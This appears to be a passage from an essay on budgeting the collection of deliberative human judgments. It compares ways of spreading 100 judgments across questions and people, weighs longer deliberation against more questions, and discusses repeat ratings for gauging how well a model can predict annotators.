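A designer who wants to estimate an average should usually spread the budget over as many questions and people as possible. Suppose that differences between questions account for 50% of the variance in deliberative judgments, lasting differences between people for 20%, and momentary noise for 30%. The table uses these invented shares to show how much the arrangement of 100 judgments can matter.

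| How the designer uses 100 judgments | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| 100 questions, 100 people, one answer each | 0.010 s² |
| 50 questions, 50 people, each answering one question twice | 0.017 s² |
| 100 questions, 10 people answering ten each | 0.028 s² |
| 20 questions, 100 people, five per question | 0.030 s² |

Repeated judgments reduce only the noise, so they are a poor way to improve an average. Relying on ten people is even worse here, because their shared leanings don't cancel out. But the cost of recruiting and testing a hundred experts may force the designer to use fewer.

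Spending more time per question is worthwhile only once a researcher has time for enough questions. Suppose ratings after 20 minutes average three points higher than ratings after two hours, and both have a standard deviation of 20. With about 33 hours of work, she could collect 100 of the shorter judgments and estimate the two-hour average with a typical error of 3.6 points, or collect 17 of the longer ones, with an error of 4.9. With ten times as much work, the errors would be about 3.1 and 1.5, so the longer judgments would give the better estimate. She could also treat the 20-minute judgments as the fast ones and pair a few of them with two-hour judgments.

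A designer who wants to train a model to predict deliberative judgments on new questions should spend first on giving people time to deliberate, because a model will learn any mistake that hurried people consistently make. Her second priority should be a wide variety of questions. If she wants to predict particular people, she should recruit fewer of them and collect many answers from each. A typical 2018 volunteer gave five answers, fewer than the eight examples that He and colleagues gave their models.

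She also needs some repeats, because we shouldn't expect a model to predict a person's judgments much better than her own earlier judgments do. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in the opposite order. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. That puts the true rate between about 47% and 82%, so a model that matched 65% of their ratings might be close to the limit or well short of it. Twenty-four repeats at $100 each would cost almost a quarter of the $10,000 budget, and narrowing the range to ten points either way would take about 85 repeats.
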